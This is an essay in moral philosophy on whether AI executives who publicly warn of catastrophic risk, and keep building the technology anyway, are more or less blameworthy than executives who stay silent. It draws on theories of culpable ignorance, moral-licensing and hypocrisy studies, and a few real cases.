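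3. If she didn't realize that throwing the report away was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on back.
4. The chain can end only at something she did while believing it was wrong.

In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) defines an akratic act as one a person does while believing she should act differently. *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness* quotes Rosen's claim that "Our first sin must be a knowing sin." Zimmerman suspects that ignorant wrongdoing rarely begins with an akratic act, in which case the argument would excuse many people we ordinarily blame.

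Wanda knows that her work is *dangerous*, but that is different from believing that it is *wrong*. If she honestly thinks that careful people should build AI, her act isn't akratic, so the theory doesn't condemn her. Rosen thinks that even if President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima, he would not be to blame if he had decided it was right after a review as thorough as the decision deserved. On this theory, "AI could kill everyone" is much less incriminating than "I ought to stop". Coxon would have been in a worse position than Amodei if he had stayed after deciding that the work should not go on.

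Most philosophers think the argument goes wrong somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero thinks that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible should hold back if it might do harm, and can be to blame if they don't. On his view, Wanda could be to blame for going ahead if she has serious doubts. William FitzPatrick thinks people can be responsible for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or dismissiveness. On his view, Una could be responsible for her ignorance if she had dismissed every warning as hype, even if it never occurred to her that she should check. Peels argues that a belief can make someone culpable even when it isn't on her mind, so an engineer who believes AI is dangerous can't escape blame by concentrating on her code.

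Elizabeth Harman and others think that being aware of the features that make an act wrong is enough to make someone blameworthy for it. In a talk quoted in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. Suppose someone built a dangerous system because he had honestly concluded that extinction was acceptable. Rosen's argument could excuse him, while Harman would blame him because he knew that people might die. Harman's view is more convincing, since it is hard to see why finding eight billion deaths acceptable should make anyone less guilty of causing them.

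Wanda can't escape responsibility by saying that her estimate was only a guess, either. In another of Rosen's examples, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't strictly know that the powder was poison, but he is just as guilty as if he had known.

The case is harder if Una tells her staff not to send her any safety results. Smith (1983) describes three traditional positions on whether people are excused for what they do out of ignorance that is their own fault. On the first, Una has no excuse for the harm she then causes. On the second, she has a partial excuse. On the third, she is fully excused for the harm and is to blame only for avoiding the results. If either of the last two is right, Silas is still worse than Una, but she has done something wrong that Wanda has not.

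### Whether the statement itself adds to the blame

A defender of Wanda can accept that her knowledge makes going ahead worse but deny that her *statement* does. Suppose a hacker publishes Silas's diary, in which he has put the chance of catastrophe at 25% for years. People find out what he knew, but he doesn't become guiltier that day. Wanda's warning is like the diary, except that she published it herself. If speaking made her guiltier than Silas, executives could reduce their guilt by keeping quiet, which is absurd.

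In practice, people can blame only those they know about. Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, and Axios reported that many others called it a terrible communications mistake. An executive who watched that happen could reasonably conclude that it is easier to keep quiet, as Silas did.

Some campaigners want to blame everyone in the industry. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* on artificial general intelligence calls them "reckless and evil" and urges people to ostracize and punish them. This at least includes those who keep quiet. But Una can't deserve that blame if she had no way of knowing, and if Silas and Wanda face the same punishment, Wanda has one less reason to speak.

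A public statement can add to the speaker's responsibility in another way, though. If Wanda's frankness persuades legislators that they can safely leave the matter to her, they are relying on her precautions, and she has a duty to tell them if she stops taking those precautions. Silas has no such duty because he gave no one that impression.

### Two separate duties

A truck driver at the top of a long hill notices that his brakes are failing. He could pull over, but he has a delivery to make, so he drives down with his hand on the horn. He has met his duty to warn the people below but broken his duty not to endanger them.

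Wanda has likewise met one duty and broken the other. Silas has broken both, while Stan, who stopped, has met both. People can therefore praise Wanda for warning them and blame her for continuing, and neither judgment cancels the other.

A truck driver who sounds the horn lowers the risk if people have time to get out of the way. A warning about superintelligence lowers the risk much less, because nobody can get out of the way, though governments might stop developers from building it.

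William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a strict version of the second duty. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he opposes imposing significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". At a minimum, he wants developers to evaluate the risk as thoroughly as possible. Wanda's warning does nothing to meet this standard, because telling people about a risk is not evidence that taking it will benefit them.

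### Moral licensing

Critics who call the warnings moral cover may mean that a warning makes the *speaker* feel entitled to go ahead. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse after doing something good. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two influential experiments on it that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001.

In one experiment, some participants read blatantly sexist statements, such as one saying that *most* women are better off at home, while others read milder versions about *some* women. Those who read the blatant statements had more to disagree with, so they had a better chance to show that they weren't sexist. Everyone then judged whether a man or a woman would better suit a job negotiating contracts for a cement company. Men who had read the blatant statements preferred a man more strongly than men who had read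 the milder ones.

In the other experiment, participants first chose among five job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. When the best applicant was a white woman, participants later more strongly preferred men for a different job, and when the best applicant was a Black man, they more strongly preferred white people.

Psychologists report such effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means the average person who had first done something good behaved worse than about 69% of the comparison group. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means people behaved better.

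| Experiment | Result for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, sexist statements | Men | 0.87 |
| Monin and Miller, sexist statements | Women | 0.10 |
| Replication of the same experiment at many sites | Both sexes | 0.14 |
| Xiao and colleagues, job applicants | Preference for white people | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues, job applicants | Preference for men | −0.50 to −0.38 |

Xiao and colleagues tested 932 people online and concluded there was no consistent effect. Early meta-analyses had put the average effect at about 0.3, but researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. A later analysis that corrected for this got 0.18 with one method and −0.05 with another.

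In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the failures. They pooled 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and separated those in which somebody could see what participants did from those in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.51 when people were observed and −0.01 when they weren't. People may relax after a good deed because they have impressed others, in which case an anonymous online experiment would miss the effect. But the two groups of experiments could also have differed in other ways.

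If Rotella and colleagues are right, an executive watched by millions is a good candidate for moral licensing. But the research they reviewed covers behavior such as donating, hiring and cheating, and they don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. Their review gives little support to the claim that warning about extinction makes an executive more willing to risk it.

Critics may also mean that a warning makes the *audience* more forgiving, regardless of how the executive feels. Xiao and colleagues explain that a good deed can act as a credential that changes how people interpret a person's later actions. Someone who has heard Wanda's warning may see her next training run as careful research and Silas's identical run as greed. In "Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky complain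 that observers are "grading on a curve" when they praise Anthropic. A warning isn't a precaution, so it doesn't earn the credit a company can fairly get for taking precautions its rivals don't.

### Hypocrites who admit it

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and three colleagues, proposes that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signaling, by condemning a wrong, that they don't commit it themselves. The Association for Psychological Science describes the paper's five studies in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

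In the first study, 619 people read about wrongs such as cheating on a chemistry exam or doping on a track team. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they didn't know how he himself behaved. In the second, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying he didn't do it. In the third, participants thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally if he had condemned the practice than if he had lied about doing it.

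The fourth study is closest to Wanda's case. When people condemned a wrong but admitted to committing it, participants judged them no more harshly than people who committed it and said nothing. In the fifth study, admitting to a different wrong of about the same seriousness didn't make participants judge the condemners less harshly.

These results suggest that people would judge Wanda no more harshly than Silas, as long as she is open about what her own company is doing. They would be less lenient with an executive who denounces "the race" but leaves out his own part in it, or one who admits that his chatbot is biased but not that it might help cause the catastrophe he warns about.

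Wanda may not be a hypocrite, though. If she says that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it, her conduct matches her words. That kind of position can also be unpopular. Huppert and three colleagues studied people who take nuanced positions on honesty, and an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, concludes that admitting to moral nuance can hurt a speaker even more than hypocrisy does. An executive who wants people to like him may therefore do better by simply condemning the race than by fully explaining when he would continue.

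These findings concern how harshly people judge others, usually for minor wrongs. Participants could be too lenient toward someone who admits to cheating, since he is still cheating.

### When the verdict changes

The example so far has included no justification for Wanda's work. If her work lowers the overall risk, as the companies argue theirs does, the order of blame changes. She is no longer reckless, because the risk she takes is justifiable. Stan may even have done wrong by stopping if that left the public in more danger, though he could have made the decision sincerely and carefully.

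If Wanda only thinks she is lowering the risk, she needs the kind of review that Rosen imagined for Truman. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something can examine its dangers critically, and wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. An executive who decided the question with colleagues who all held shares would have a weak case for calling a mistake honest.

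Some people who warn of catastrophe don't claim that continuing to build AI lowers the risk. In June 2025 Musk said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the *Terminator* films real. He then decided that it was happening with or without him, and said "I'd rather be a participant." He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Wanting to see the outcome doesn't excuse imposing a risk the way a surgeon's aim of helping the patient does.

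How much credit Wanda gets for warning depends on what she says and to whom. If she says only that AI "carries risks", she gives the public almost nothing to act on, but she can still claim later that she warned everyone. If she tells a conference that the odds of catastrophe are one in four and then reassures legislators, she has withheld that estimate from the people best able to act on it.

Soares and Yudkowsky accuse Anthropic of routinely playing down its activities to the public and to lawmakers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites as an example testimony to Congress that compared AI models to cars and airplanes. The comparison understates a danger to everyone on Earth, but it was also a way of asking for rules, because cars and airplanes kill people and governments regulate both heavily.

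Wanda loses most of the credit for her warning if she opposes the measures it calls for. A man who shouts "fire" and then argues against unlocking the exits has undone much of the good he did. It would be unfair to hold every objection to a bill against her, since she may think that particular law would fail. In that case, she should propose one that would restrict her own company at least as much.

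OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is hard to defend on these grounds. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and the bill would remove that threat for a developer that was merely negligent.

### The executive and the company

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. A company's leaders and its researchers may know much the same about the danger, but the leaders have far more control. Hubinger can refuse to work on a model, while Amodei can stop Anthropic from training it. If both carry on, Amodei is more responsible, even though Hubinger gave the blunter warning.

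A company can be responsible as well. The *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant, so in principle a company could be reckless in the legal sense. That matters when no one person seems to have made the decision, for instance because one team measured the danger, another set the release date and a third wrote the reassuring press release. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, including some who bought their shares long after the decision. Punishing only the company would let the people who voted to go ahead keep their salaries and reputations.

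An executive's warning also doesn't settle the company's obligations. If he tells television viewers that AI might kill them while his company's lobbyists tell legislators not to worry, the company has not been frank, even though he has. Since he is in charge of the lobbyists, he is responsible for what they say too.

As an employee, Coxon could stop only by resigning. If Amodei, who runs the company, decided that the work was wrong, resigning would end his own part in it, but the company would continue. He could do far more by staying and trying to shut the training down.
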